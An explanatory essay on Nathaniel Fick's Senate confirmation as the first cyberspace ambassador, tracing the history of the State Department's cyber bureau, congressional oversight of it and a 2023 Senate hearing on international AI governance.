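# Nathaniel Fick's Senate confirmation and the oversight of the State Department's cyber bureau

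## Why the State Department created a cyber bureau in 2022

Nathaniel Fick, the first US Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy, led the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) from September 2022 to January 2025. The bureau conducts American diplomacy on cybersecurity, telecommunications, internet freedom and digital policy, including artificial intelligence. Fick, who was not a career diplomat, had served as a Marine in Iraq and Afghanistan, then run a Washington think tank and a software company. Senator Angus King of Maine described this background when he introduced Fick at his Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (*Nominations*, 2022).

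An Ambassador at Large is responsible for a subject rather than a country, but needs the Senate's consent like any other ambassador. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (the committee) examines State Department nominees before the full Senate votes, so Fick had to answer its questions before he could start work. Members of Congress had already been arguing with the department since 2017 over whether a cyber bureau should exist, what it should cover and where it should sit in the hierarchy.

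### The coordinator's office and its closure

In February 2011 the State Department set up an Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues within the Secretary of State's office. Christopher Painter ran it until 2017. The office led the department's diplomacy on cyber issues and dealt with other federal agencies working on them, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Responsibility for the subject remained divided, with the economic bureau handling internet governance, digital trade and data privacy, and the human rights bureau handling internet freedom.

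Insurance Journal (2017) reported in July that Secretary of State Rex Tillerson meant to fold the office into the economic bureau as part of a department-wide reorganization, and that the coordinator would lose his direct line to the Secretary. A critic quoted there called the economic bureau a "backwater". The Hill's *Tillerson moves to close State cyber office* reports that Tillerson confirmed the plan in a letter to Bob Corker, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the committee, and asked Congress for its views. By then, what remained of the office was small, with 23 staff and nearly $5.5 million in support costs, according to Defense Daily's *Tillerson Details Plan To Shut Down State Cyber Office*.

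Most of the commentary was hostile. Fidler dissented in *U.S. Cyber Diplomacy Requires More than an Office*, arguing that keeping the office made sense only if the White House treated cyber diplomacy as a priority, and that it did not.

The department later told GAO that the coordinator's office kept working after what is usually called its closure, and that from mid-2018 it reported informally to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. The office still had positions to transfer when the new bureau opened in 2022. But it had lost Painter and its place in the Secretary's office, and Congress set out to reverse those losses.

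### The Cyber Diplomacy Act

The House passed the first Cyber Diplomacy Act, H.R. 3776, by voice vote on January 17, 2018, according to LegiScan's *US HB3776*. In a February 6 letter to Ed Royce, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Tillerson (2018) proposed a new Bureau for Cyberspace and the Digital Economy. It would combine the coordinator's office with the economic bureau's telecommunications office under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The letter arrived during a House hearing at which Painter was testifying. Defense One's *State Dept. Reverses Course, Plans to Launch Cyber and Digital Economy Bureau* (2018) attributed the department's apparent reversal to pressure from Congress.

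The Senate committee took up the House bill that June. Corker's substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2018* (2018), would have created an Office of Cyberspace and the Digital Economy with a Senate-confirmed head and twenty-one duties, including cybercrime, deterrence, data flows, radio spectrum and human rights online. Many of these duties match the list Tillerson had attached to his letter, some almost word for word, so the committee and the department nearly agreed on the office's scope in the first half of 2018.

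Tillerson and Corker differed on whom the new bureau should report to. Most State Department bureaus report to one of several under secretaries, each responsible for a field of work, and the choice of under secretary largely determines which colleagues a bureau works with and whose priorities it serves. Tillerson wanted the bureau under the Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment. Corker's text required it, for the first four years, to report to the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, who oversees the regional bureaus, or to someone higher.

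The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the cyber diplomacy bill on June 26, 2018. Corker said in the committee's *Corker Applauds Committee Passage of Cyber Diplomacy Bill* that it would "focus and centralize" the State Department's cyber diplomacy. The bill never became law. A successor, H.R. 739, had 29 co-sponsors and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2019, but the full House did not consider it before that Congress ended.

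### Security alone, or the whole subject

By then the department had reversed itself again. In June 2019 it told Congress that it planned to create a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies, with 80 full-time staff and a projected budget of $20.8 million, under the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. The bureau would absorb the coordinator's office and a small office for emerging security challenges. The economic and human rights bureaus would keep responsibility for the digital economy and internet freedom.

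This was the main dispute, and it underlay the quarrels over names and reporting lines. State officials told GAO that they considered the other subjects "separate and distinct" from security. The formal notice to Congress gave three reasons for the design: to align cyber security with the department's other international security work, to improve coordination with the national security agencies, and to build lasting technical capacity. The plan had some outside support. In July 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, recommended a bureau with the same name and the same place under arms control.

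One argument for a single broad bureau is that American diplomats negotiating over security proposals can be arguing about free speech at the same time. In January 2015, China, Russia and four Central Asian states proposed an international code of conduct for "information security", which Corker's bill cited as a possible pretext for restricting political dissent. Under the 2019 plan, security and free speech belonged to different bureaus reporting to different under secretaries.

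The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had chartered to propose a national strategy for cyberspace, took the broad view in March 2020. King was a member. Its *CSC Final Report* recommended that Congress create and fund a bureau at State with the same name as the one in the department's own narrow plan, but broader duties. The bureau would promote norms of responsible state behavior (voluntary rules on what states should and should not do in cyberspace), organize diplomatic responses to attacks, advocate for internet freedom, work for a secure digital economy and help partner countries fight cybercrime. Its head would be a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary with the rank of ambassador, reporting to the Under Secretary for Political Affairs or someone higher, as in Corker's bill.

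By the summer of 2020, two federal commissions had endorsed a "Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies," but they meant different things by the name. A claim that the Solarium commission backed the department's plan is therefore unclear unless it specifies which plan.

### GAO's two criticisms

The leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Democrat Eliot Engel and Republican Michael McCaul, asked GAO to review the department's planning. McCaul was not neutral, since he was the main sponsor of the Cyber Diplomacy Act. GAO's two reports, however, addressed only procedure, not whether a security bureau was a good idea.

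For its first report, published in September 2020, GAO interviewed officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, all of which work with State on cyber diplomacy. The officials said that State had not involved them in its plan for the new bureau and that they did not know about it. State confirmed that it had consulted none of the six departments. GAO recommended that State consult them to find out whether the bureau would duplicate work or split it up further.

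The department refused, replying that this was an internal reform in which other agencies were not "stakeholders." It said that, as far as it knew, none of them had consulted State before reorganizing their own cyber offices. State had consulted Congress, as required. It added that its existing ways of coordinating with those agencies already avoided duplication and that it did not plan to change them.

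The point about other agencies' habits is fair but limited. The last point fits badly with the department's own case, because one of its three stated reasons for wanting the bureau was better coordination with other agencies. GAO noted this, and also that State had offered no evidence for either half of the claim.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved the security bureau anyway on January 7, 2021, less than two weeks before the administration ended. MeriTalk's *State Must Provide Sufficient Evidence for CSET, GAO Says* reports that members of Congress objected to the timing, including King and Representative Mike Gallagher, the co-chairs of the Solarium commission.

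Three weeks later, GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021) examined what the department had based its design on. GAO had asked for the data and evidence behind it and received briefing slides and a memo to the Secretary. The slides, from June 2018, set out four options. Three would have placed cyber and digital policy together under a single under secretary (economic, political or arms control), and the fourth would have split them between the economic and arms control sides. The department chose the split, although its slides listed three drawbacks. The work would not align cleanly under one bureau, coordination would be difficult where economic and security questions overlapped, and two senior officials would have to agree before the department could take a position.

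GAO found nothing in the memo about how State would deal with these problems. It also found no analysis behind the resources State had proposed for the bureau. The memo and the notice to Congress differed on which offices would merge and on the bureau's overall mission.

State disputed this too. It said the coordinator's office had been reporting informally to the arms control under secretary since mid-2018 without coordination problems. This trial of the arrangement was the closest the department came to offering evidence, but GAO could not verify the claim because State had not given it contacts in the other bureaus.

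The Biden administration did not carry out Pompeo's plan and acted on both of GAO's recommendations. Love-Grayer (2025), in *Cyber Diplomacy*, testimony by a GAO director to a House subcommittee, says that State met senior officials from Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and the White House in May and June 2021, assessed its gaps in staff and skills, and spent months reviewing proposals with people inside and outside the department. GAO closed both recommendations as implemented, though its note on the consultations mentions neither Energy nor the Treasury, two of the six departments that had been left out before.

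### The bureau that opened in April 2022

Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the new plan in the autumn of 2021. McCaul welcomed it as consistent with his own bill (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul on Plans for Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*). The bureau began work on April 4, 2022. According to Powers's *State Department launches new cyber bureau*, Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, ran it until the president's nominee could take over.

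It had three policy units:

- **International Cyberspace Security** handles diplomacy on the stability and security of cyberspace, including talks on norms of responsible state behavior.
- **International Information and Communications Policy** promotes competitive and secure telecommunications networks, 5G among them, and works on licensing, sanctions and supply chains.
- **Digital Freedom** covers privacy, human rights and civic engagement online.

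A fourth unit did the bureau's strategic planning, handled its press and congressional relations, and managed its foreign assistance programs.

The new bureau's formal structure reflected the broad view. Pompeo's bureau excluded the economic and human rights work that two of these three units do, so Miller and Izaguirre cannot be right in *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2023) that the Biden administration kept its responsibilities "mostly the same". Tillerson's proposal of February 2018 is a closer precedent. The organization chart in GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) shows two offices moving into the new bureau with all their positions, the same two that Tillerson had wanted to merge.

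GAO counted only six staff in the Digital Freedom unit, compared with 37 in each of the first two units, and the human rights bureau kept its own internet freedom programs. The head of CDP reported to the Deputy Secretary of State, a higher level than the bills had required. Because the Deputy Secretary ranks above all the under secretaries, this also ended the argument over which of them should oversee the bureau.

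### What the committee can do

The department had created the bureau on its own authority, so a later Secretary could have dissolved it the same way. Axios' *State Department kicks off new cyber diplomacy endeavor* made this point in the autumn of 2022, when the House had passed another Cyber Diplomacy Act but the Senate committee had not yet voted on it. At Fick's hearing in August, King had urged his colleagues to pass a law so that the office would not "come and go" with each administration. Congress passed one that December.

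The committee's strongest tool is writing an authorizing law, which can create an office, list its duties and fix its place in the hierarchy, as Corker's text tried to do. The committee can also hold hearings on nominees and decide whether to send them on to the full Senate. After a hearing, members can submit questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. Once an official is in office, the committee can call that official back to testify. Hearings and written questions produce statements and promises, but these do not bind the department as a statute does.

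The appropriations committees mostly control the department's funding, which they set each year, and a bureau that exists in law can still be short of staff. Their bills also generally require State to notify Congress at least 15 days before it spends money to create, close, rename or restructure a bureau, though State doesn't need Congress's consent. This requirement brought the 2019 plan to light, and members objected to it. A year and a half later, the department had not created the bureau.

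## The 2022 nomination hearing and confirmation

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard Fick on the morning of August 3, 2022, in a session of just under two hours that he shared with four other nominees. Three were career diplomats nominated to posts in Mali, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Côte d'Ivoire. The fourth, Michael Schiffer, was leaving the committee's staff for the US Agency for International Development. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, presided, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota was ranking member, the senior Republican at the session. According to the committee's transcript, five senators questioned Fick, and four of them asked only one question each.

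King spent much of his introduction of Fick urging the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to pass the Cyber Diplomacy Act. He said the committee had planned to take up the bill that day but had postponed it because of NATO business. But at a committee business meeting the same day, the chairman, Robert Menendez of New Jersey, attributed the delay to a request to hold over the State Department authorization bill, which contained a version of the act. He said the committee would take up that bill in September.

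Fick's think tank was the Center for a New American Security, and his company, Endgame, made cybersecurity software. By the time of the hearing, he was a general manager at Elastic, another software firm, according to The Hill's *Portman warns against overlap in government cyber leadership*. He had also co-chaired a Council on Foreign Relations task force on cyberspace, and two senators later cited its report in their questions. The Record's *US cyberspace ambassador nominee lays out ambitious agenda* reports that more than 100 security specialists from both parties had signed a letter urging his quick confirmation. Painter, the former coordinator, also sent a letter urging this.

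### What Fick proposed

Fick's opening statement named three areas of policy. On state behavior, he wanted countries to follow the norms for cyberspace more closely. All UN members have endorsed these norms as part of a framework that also applies international law to cyberspace. He conceded that norms unite allies more than they dissuade adversaries, so the United States would also have to deter attacks and impose "meaningful consequences" on governments that carry them out or shelter criminal groups.

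On the digital economy, Fick wanted data to flow freely across borders with protection for users' privacy. He also wanted secure telecommunications networks and internet governance that includes companies and civil society as well as governments. For him, digital freedom meant helping people use technology to exercise their rights, and opposing governments that use it for repression.

Menendez asked Fick for his top priorities, which Fick described as concentric rings. At the center were the bureau's team and a culture in which career diplomats would see technical knowledge as good for their careers. He could imagine the department one day expecting such knowledge of every candidate to lead an embassy. Next came the State Department's "rightful place" among the agencies that make cyber policy. The outermost ring held the problems abroad, of which Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the most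 urgent. He called digital competition with China "probably the defining strategic question of my generation".

Two of the three rings concerned Washington, which is reasonable for a four-month-old bureau. The department's standing among agencies was also at issue that summer. State and the Defense Department had recently been negotiating over who controls cyber operations, and the administration had given State a say in certain military ones, according to CyberScoop's *State Department needs more cyber policy muscle, says cyberspace ambassador nominee*. Menendez agreed with Fick that State sometimes "does not get its due".

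### Alternatives to Huawei

Rounds asked Fick how he would use a fund to develop alternatives to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, and to encourage Open Radio Access Networks (Open RAN), a design that lets operators combine parts from different suppliers. A defense law for fiscal year 2021 had set up the fund to help allies adopt secure telecommunications equipment, and Congress had just financed it through the CHIPS Act, a package of support for the semiconductor industry.

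This drew the most specific spoken answer of the morning. Fick suggested working with the European Commission, through the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, to finance secure infrastructure in third countries. He also suggested promoting Open RAN in the Indo-Pacific with the other members of the Quad (Australia, India and Japan). He promised to engage with Congress before and during any spending.

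Menendez followed up in writing. He put the sum at $500 million over five years for telecommunications security and semiconductor supply chains combined, and asked whether Fick would keep the committee fully informed about its use. Fick answered "Yes" and offered regular updates on the programs.

### Portman's objection

Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, doubted that the government needed another senior cyber official. He listed the existing ones: a deputy national security adviser for cyber, a chief information security officer at the White House budget office, the National Cyber Director, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. He was concerned about accountability, and said that after the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, everyone had blamed everyone else.

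He then read from the statute that created the National Cyber Director. It makes the director the President's principal adviser on coordinating "diplomatic and other efforts to develop norms and international consensus around responsible state behavior". The first policy area in Fick's opening statement was nearly the same.

Fick said he shared the concern and that his years in the military and business had taught him to value a clear chain of command. But he argued that the new post filled a gap. When he ran a company that dealt with the government on cybersecurity, CISA, the White House and the Defense Department had a strong presence in the field, but State did not. "Diplomacy should be our tool of first resort," he said. He had known the National Cyber Director, the deputy national security adviser and the head of CISA for more than a decade, and was confident they could divide the work.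 He hoped to leave lines of responsibility that would "outlive any individual".

This is a persuasive case for having a cyber ambassador, but it does not resolve the overlap that Portman had read out, because State's absence from the field does not determine who should lead on norms once State is present. Fick proposed no division of work with the National Cyber Director, and his confidence rested on knowing the people who held the other jobs in 2022. Portman nonetheless thanked him for recognizing the problem and did not press him further.

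In a narrower written version of the question, Menendez asked where Fick's responsibilities would begin and end, given that CISA had just opened an office in London and was signing agreements with foreign governments. Fick replied that State arranges contacts between foreign governments and American agencies with technical expertise, which CISA supplies. His answer gave at least the outline of a boundary, but he did not say what would happen if CISA arranged its own contacts.

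### Partnerships, deterrence and the open internet

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had introduced a bill with Menendez and Senator Mark Warner to create an office at State for technology partnerships with allies, covering standards, joint research, export controls and investment screening. Young asked Fick whether State was the right agency to lead this work and whether it had the resources and expertise. Fick said it was the right agency, though defense, intelligence and economic agencies would have parts of the work. He did not answer the question about resources and expertise.

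Young also asked what tools other than sanctions could make states respect the norms. Fick replied that "we have not fully extended deterrence into the cyber domain". He argued that adversaries attack the United States digitally because they know how it would respond to a physical attack, so the country should use all its diplomatic, economic, informational and, if necessary, military power to impose consequences for digital attacks too. This explains why deterrence fails, but Fick named no specific tools. James Risch of Idaho, the committee's ranking Republican, asked in writing how to restore deterrence. Fick answered somewhat more concretely that he would build a voluntary coalition of states to organize joint responses to serious incidents.

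Booker asked which parts of the Declaration for the Future of the Internet Fick would put first. The United States and some 60 partners had announced the declaration, a statement of principles for an open and secure internet, in April. Fick said he would try to win more signatories by telling a positive story about technology, but he did not choose among the declaration's aims. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, later asked how he would recruit those signatories. Fick proposed that the United States and partner governments jointly approach countries that had not signed.

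### The written answers

Menendez had told the nominees that they would advance to a committee vote only once they gave substantive written answers. He, Risch, Markey and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, all sent questions to Fick, some of them sharper than any he had faced at the hearing.

One of Menendez's questions concerned National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a 2018 document that sets out how the government approves cyber operations abroad. He asked Fick to commit to getting the committee's staff access to it. Fick promised to convey the committee's interest to the White House and to "advocate for maximum transparency". His reply brought the committee no closer to access, though a State Department official could hardly promise to hand over a presidential memorandum.

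Menendez also pointed to a weakness in the bureau's design. Deputy assistant secretaries led the security and telecommunications units, while the Digital Freedom unit had "a coordinator with little support". Fick specifically committed to giving the unit the resources it needed and having its coordinator recognized as the equivalent of a deputy assistant secretary. He was less forthcoming about the internet freedom and cybercrime work that remained in other bureaus. He wrote that the offices involved had handled that division successfully before and that he would continue the partnership. The department had told GAO much the same in 2020, when it defended its existing ways of coordinating with other agencies.

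In the exchanges with Fick, artificial intelligence came up only in writing, when Risch asked what part the bureau would play in maintaining American leadership in AI and other new technologies. Fick replied that the bureau would work alongside a planned Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH). He listed the international forums where the department discussed AI policy, including the G7, the G20, the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development and the Global Partnership on AI. He said he would hire specialists, expand training and consult companies and universities to keep up with the pace of change.

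Risch also asked whether the bureau saw potential in any emerging technologies. Fick named AI first, in a list with the Internet of Things, blockchain, Web 3.0, 6G and Open RAN. He told the committee where American diplomats would discuss AI but said little about the positions they would take. The exchange fairly reflects how little urgency either side attached to AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later.

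Fick also did not explain how the bureau and S/TECH would share the subject. Menendez asked him to commit to *consulting* the committee on significant decisions about the new office. Fick answered that the department would continue to keep the committee *informed*. The change in wording is significant because at the hearing he had agreed, like every nominee, to consult while policies were still taking shape.

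Rubio's questions were mostly about China. When he asked, "Is the Chinese Communist Party a threat to the United States?", Fick wrote of a possible "decisive decade" of competition and of the administration's strategy to "compete responsibly", but did not answer yes or no. Schiffer, answering the same question for his own post, began with "Yes." Fick was direct about TikTok, writing that apps from developers with close ties to the party put their users' privacy at risk, and that he did not use them and tried to stop his children from using them. When Rubio asked whether the department kept a list of apps vulnerable to surveillance by authoritarian governments, Fick described the interagency reviews the department took part in but did not say whether a list existed.

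### Four promises and two votes

Before closing the hearing, Booker read out the committee's standard questions, which he called perfunctory but important. All five nominees said yes to each, and so promised:

- to appear before the committee, and make officials from their offices available, when invited;
- to keep the committee fully and currently informed about their activities;
- to consult it meaningfully while policies were in development, and not merely notify it afterward;
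- to respond promptly to its requests for briefings and information.

Booker remarked that the yes to the question about consultation was quieter than the others. Rounds added that the committee asks these questions because its duties include oversight as well as advice and consent.

The committee approved Fick on September 14. At the same meeting, it approved the State Department authorization bill it had held over in August, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022). In the transcript of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2022), Menendez calls Fick "highly-qualified" and urges colleagues to support him.

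The full Senate confirmed Fick the next day, six weeks after the hearing. The U.S. Senate's *Floor Activity* (2022) lists the confirmation as a voice vote, although the Senate held recorded votes that day on a judge and on the head of the Transportation Security Administration. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Confirms Nathaniel Fick as Head of State Department’s Cyberspace, Digital Policy* quotes a statement in which King called the confirmation unanimous. In a voice vote, senators call out together and clerks record no names, so we know only that no senator forced a roll call. Even Portman had expressed doubts about how the government was organized, not about Fick.

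Fick started work the following week. Axios reports that his first trip was to a conference of the International Telecommunication Union in Bucharest. Menendez had asked about this meeting in writing because an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, was running against a Russian to lead the organization, which sets standards for global telecommunications networks. Fick had promised to coordinate with allies to avoid splitting their votes. Bogdan-Martin won, but her campaign had begun well before Fick took office.

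### The law of December 2022

The statute King wanted became law on December 23, 2022, when the State Department authorization act was enacted as part of the annual defense authorization law. Section 9502 of that law is the counterpart of section 502, on the cyber bureau, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *S. 4653 Managers Substitute Amendment*. Section 9502(a) added the bureau to the statute that organizes the department, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *Organization of Department of State* show. A Secretary of State could therefore no longer abolish the bureau simply by reversing Blinken's decision. The section also makes the head of the bureau the department's principal official for cyberspace policy and lists more than a dozen duties.

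Section 9501 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* sets out the policy that the bureau serves, which covers all three of Fick's policy areas. Its objectives include clarifying how international law applies in cyberspace, reducing the risk of escalation, promoting technical standards and working with countries that share American values. Under the policy, the United States should also seek commitments from other governments not to steal trade secrets by hacking or damage another country's critical infrastructure. Those governments should also commit to protecting human rights online, and to not restricting the flow of data across borders or requiring companies to store it locally.

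Section 9503 gave the President, acting through the Secretary of State, one year to produce an international cyberspace and digital policy strategy. The strategy had to be public, with a classified annex if necessary, and the Secretary had to brief the committee within 30 days of its completion. The law also requires the strategy to be updated within 90 days of any material change in the policy it describes, and within a year of each new president's inauguration.

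Of the strategy's nine required elements, several cover ground where Fick had offered mostly assurances:

| Question to Fick | What the strategy must contain |
|---|---|
| Young and Risch: what can deter attacks? | A review of the tools available to the President, how far the government has used them, and whether they have worked |
| Young: does State have the resources and expertise? | A review of whether its budget, technical expertise, legal authorities and staff are adequate |
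| Portman: who is responsible for what? | A review of whether State is properly organized and coordinated with other agencies |

The committee's bill had contained a version of the Cyber Diplomacy Act before Fick testified, so the committee was not reacting to his answers. But the law meant that it no longer had to rely on a nominee's good intentions on these points, because the administration had to give Congress a written assessment by December 23, 2023.

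## AI diplomacy and the committee's November 2023 hearing

When the committee considered Fick's nomination, artificial intelligence came up only in writing. On November 15, 2023, the committee held a full hearing on it, and nine senators asked questions. In the year since ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration had gathered promises on AI safety, first from American companies and then from other governments. Fick presented this as American leadership, but several senators doubted that the governments they worried about most would keep such promises.

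### Who worked on AI

Fick had not explained in 2022 how CDP and S/TECH would divide AI diplomacy. S/TECH opened on January 3, 2023, with Seth Center as deputy envoy. The U.S. State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) lists its remit as AI, biotechnology, advanced computing and quantum information. A year later, GAO reported that S/TECH led the department's AI diplomacy but answered to the Deputy Secretary through Fick. Officials said that roles on cyber issues remained deliberately shared across the department.

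Fick therefore spoke for both offices at the hearing. He also argued the American case to foreign ministers in person. CDP managed the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership, an aid program that was to pay for AI projects abroad.

The other witness, Matthew Graviss, handled the department's own use of AI. He had been its chief data officer since 2020 and had just become its first chief AI officer. His office, the Center for Analytics, had received more than 350 project requests in three years. One of its systems helps decide which diplomatic cables to declassify. Graviss said it was more than 97 percent accurate and reduced human effort by 60 percent. When Risch asked him what the "AI police" would look like, Graviss replied that his role was internal, which left the questions about foreign governments to Fick.

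### From company promises to Bletchley Park

According to Fick, U.S. diplomacy on AI began with the voluntary commitments that seven leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. He summarized the commitments as safety (models should not return the most dangerous results), security (companies should protect the models themselves) and trust (users should be able to recognize AI-generated content).

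The G7 followed with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its eleven voluntary actions include identifying risks, reporting publicly and researching safety, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. G7 leaders welcomed the code on October 30. The same day, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

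In early November, Fick attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration there on identifying AI's risks and basing policy on them.

Fick wrote, with good grounds, that the White House commitments had "directly inspired" the principles in the G7 code. The wider effort also involved international organizations and China. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a commentary for the American Society of International Law, lists earlier AI principles from the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO, some from 2019. It also lists a Chinese initiative on AI governance that Xi Jinping introduced two weeks before the G7 code.

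### Why would China or Russia comply?

Benjamin Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, had replaced Menendez as chairman. He accepted that voluntary standards could work among allies but asked what would restrain China, Russia or North Korea, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). Fick defended the voluntary approach, saying it was quick and left American companies free to innovate. Cardin interrupted to ask what incentives or penalties the department was negotiating for countries that broke the rules.

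Fick gave three answers:

- The United States should innovate faster than its competitors.
- Export controls should keep the most advanced chips away from adversaries.
- A broad coalition should establish norms for these technologies. Adversaries would then have to follow the norms or stand outside them, which would give the United States the "moral authority" to call them out.

Only the export controls impose a penalty, and the United States had adopted those on its own. Fick did not name anything the department was negotiating with an adversary. Cardin reminded him that Congress had often needed to push administrations to impose sanctions, and said it might have to act on its own again.

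Risch asked whether anybody thought China or Russia would comply voluntarily when it suited them not to. Fick clarified that companies had made the voluntary commitments, but he wanted them to become the basis of codes for governments. He conceded that controlling access to these technologies was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". He said that if North Korea could build nuclear weapons under sanctions, developing sophisticated software would be much easier.

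That comparison also weakens Fick's case for export controls. Chips are physical goods, so governments can restrict them more easily than software. But in an August interview with The Washington Times (2024), he questioned how well restrictions would work over the long run. He said that countering rivals in frontier AI meant throttling their talent, data or computing power, but that a country could not keep winning a race by "kneecapping your opponent".

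He evidently had the most faith in innovating faster. This may well be the best way to stay ahead, but it does not resolve Cardin's concern, because a country with the second-best AI can still use it for disinformation or surveillance.

Cardin asked in writing whether it had been appropriate for China to take part at Bletchley, given its use of AI to repress Uyghurs and Tibetans. Fick replied that the British hosts had decided whom to invite. He did not say whether they had been right, but he argued that China's endorsement of a text mentioning human rights and transparency helped align international norms with American interests. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked how Fick weighed the tradeoffs of including China in AI negotiations. Fick wrote that global talks would have to involve China, but he did not name any tradeoffs.

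This and his answer at the hearing make the norms strategy difficult to test. Either response from China to a declaration would count as a success, since signing would spread the norm and refusing would isolate China, but neither would show whether China has changed what it does with AI.

Cardin also asked in writing whether the G7 process would lead to anything enforceable. Fick explained why governments should begin with voluntary principles, and wrote that domestic regulations, some of them perhaps enforceable, could inform international discussions. He made no prediction about the G7 code. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to develop tools for monitoring the code, but companies still report on their conduct voluntarily. Shamir and Khullar (2025) write in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of advanced AI was mostly absent from the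 G7's discussions by the June 2025 summit.

### AI and nuclear launch

Biden was due to meet Xi on the day of the hearing, and press reports had suggested they would pledge to limit AI in nuclear weapons systems. Menendez asked why such an agreement with China would matter and whether the administration would extend it to other countries. Fick welcomed communication between the two presidents and pointed to a US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

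Menendez said he did not object to communication, but he asked whether the United States sought an understanding on using AI in nuclear launches at all, and how anyone would enforce it. Fick said that a human must be "in the loop" for any lethal system. He called enforcement "exactly the right" question and referred it to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

The Foreign Service Journal's *State Officials Talk AI on the Hill* (2024) reports that 45 countries had joined the military declaration by then, but not Russia or China. Biden and Xi agreed that day to hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. A year later in Peru, according to the White House, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no way to verify this, so Menendez's second question remained unanswered.

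Menendez also promised a written question about workers who label data for AI systems, some for as little as a dollar an hour. He asked for "a responsive answer", and Cardin said he wanted to see it too. The published record contains neither the question nor an answer.

### Europe's AI Act

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, worried that the European Union's AI Act, then in its final negotiations, would set the rules for American companies. Companies often adopt European standards worldwide because it is easier than making separate products. He asked what the Act would do to innovation.

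Fick had three objections to the draft. It was first written before ChatGPT appeared, so it was already out of date. It would hinder law enforcement cooperation, for example on facial recognition at borders. And companies on both sides of the Atlantic complained that it did too little to protect intellectual property, which would deter entrepreneurs from building AI businesses in Europe.

The first objection applies better to the original draft than to the bill as it stood in November 2023, since Ricketts himself noted that European legislators were still working on generative AI. For the third, Fick relayed what companies had told the department and offered the committee no independent evidence.

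Ricketts then asked what State was doing to slow the Act down. Fick said he had raised these points with a German minister in Washington, with European officials at Bletchley and, the week before, with President Emmanuel Macron in France. He argued that Europe had regulated itself out of the cloud computing business and should not do the same with AI. He had earlier proposed to Menendez that allies pursue "digital solidarity" in place of Europe's digital sovereignty.

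The EU approved the Act in May 2024, but by late 2026 it had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The G7 code may have influenced the Act more than Fick's objections did. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act told the center the code had directly inspired some sections. If they were right, some of the voluntary principles became enforceable through the law that Fick was criticizing.

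Ricketts and Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, also asked about other allies. Fick told Ricketts that Britain was leaning strongly toward the American model. Kaine wanted Australia to be aligned as well, because it planned to develop AI with the United States and Britain under their AUKUS defense partnership. Fick said that Australia had signed the Bletchley declaration, "so I think we are fully aligned." China had signed it too, so the signature was weak evidence of alignment. When Kaine asked what the three AUKUS countries could do together on AI, Fick talked mostly about undersea cables and data centers in the Pacific.

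### The trade decision

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked about the US Trade Representative's recent decision to stop supporting several digital trade rules in negotiations at the World Trade Organization. These included rules protecting cross-border data flows and limiting requirements to store data locally.

Van Hollen first had Fick agree that authoritarian governments fear the open flow of information. He then asked whether the trade office had consulted Fick, who answered, "I read about the decision in the press, Senator."

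The December 2022 law had made it American policy to oppose the restrictions at issue, but another agency had changed the American position without asking Fick, the department's principal cyber official. He had taken the job more than a year earlier, aiming to secure State's "rightful place" among the agencies, and still had no say on a central question in his field.

Asked whether the decision undermined the principles he had just endorsed, Fick said only that State advocated a free and open internet, including the free flow of data. Van Hollen acknowledged that Fick was there as part of an administration. Fick did agree, in response to a general question from Todd Young, that prioritizing digital trade in negotiations was important to American competitiveness.

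Fick was more guarded in his written answers. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked whether the decision reflected a consensus among agencies, and Cardin asked how it affected Fick's diplomacy. Fick replied to both with a statement of continued support for data flows, an open internet and governments' ability to regulate in the public interest. He answered neither question, though he promised Coons that State would work with other agencies on the matter.

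### Existing forums or a new club

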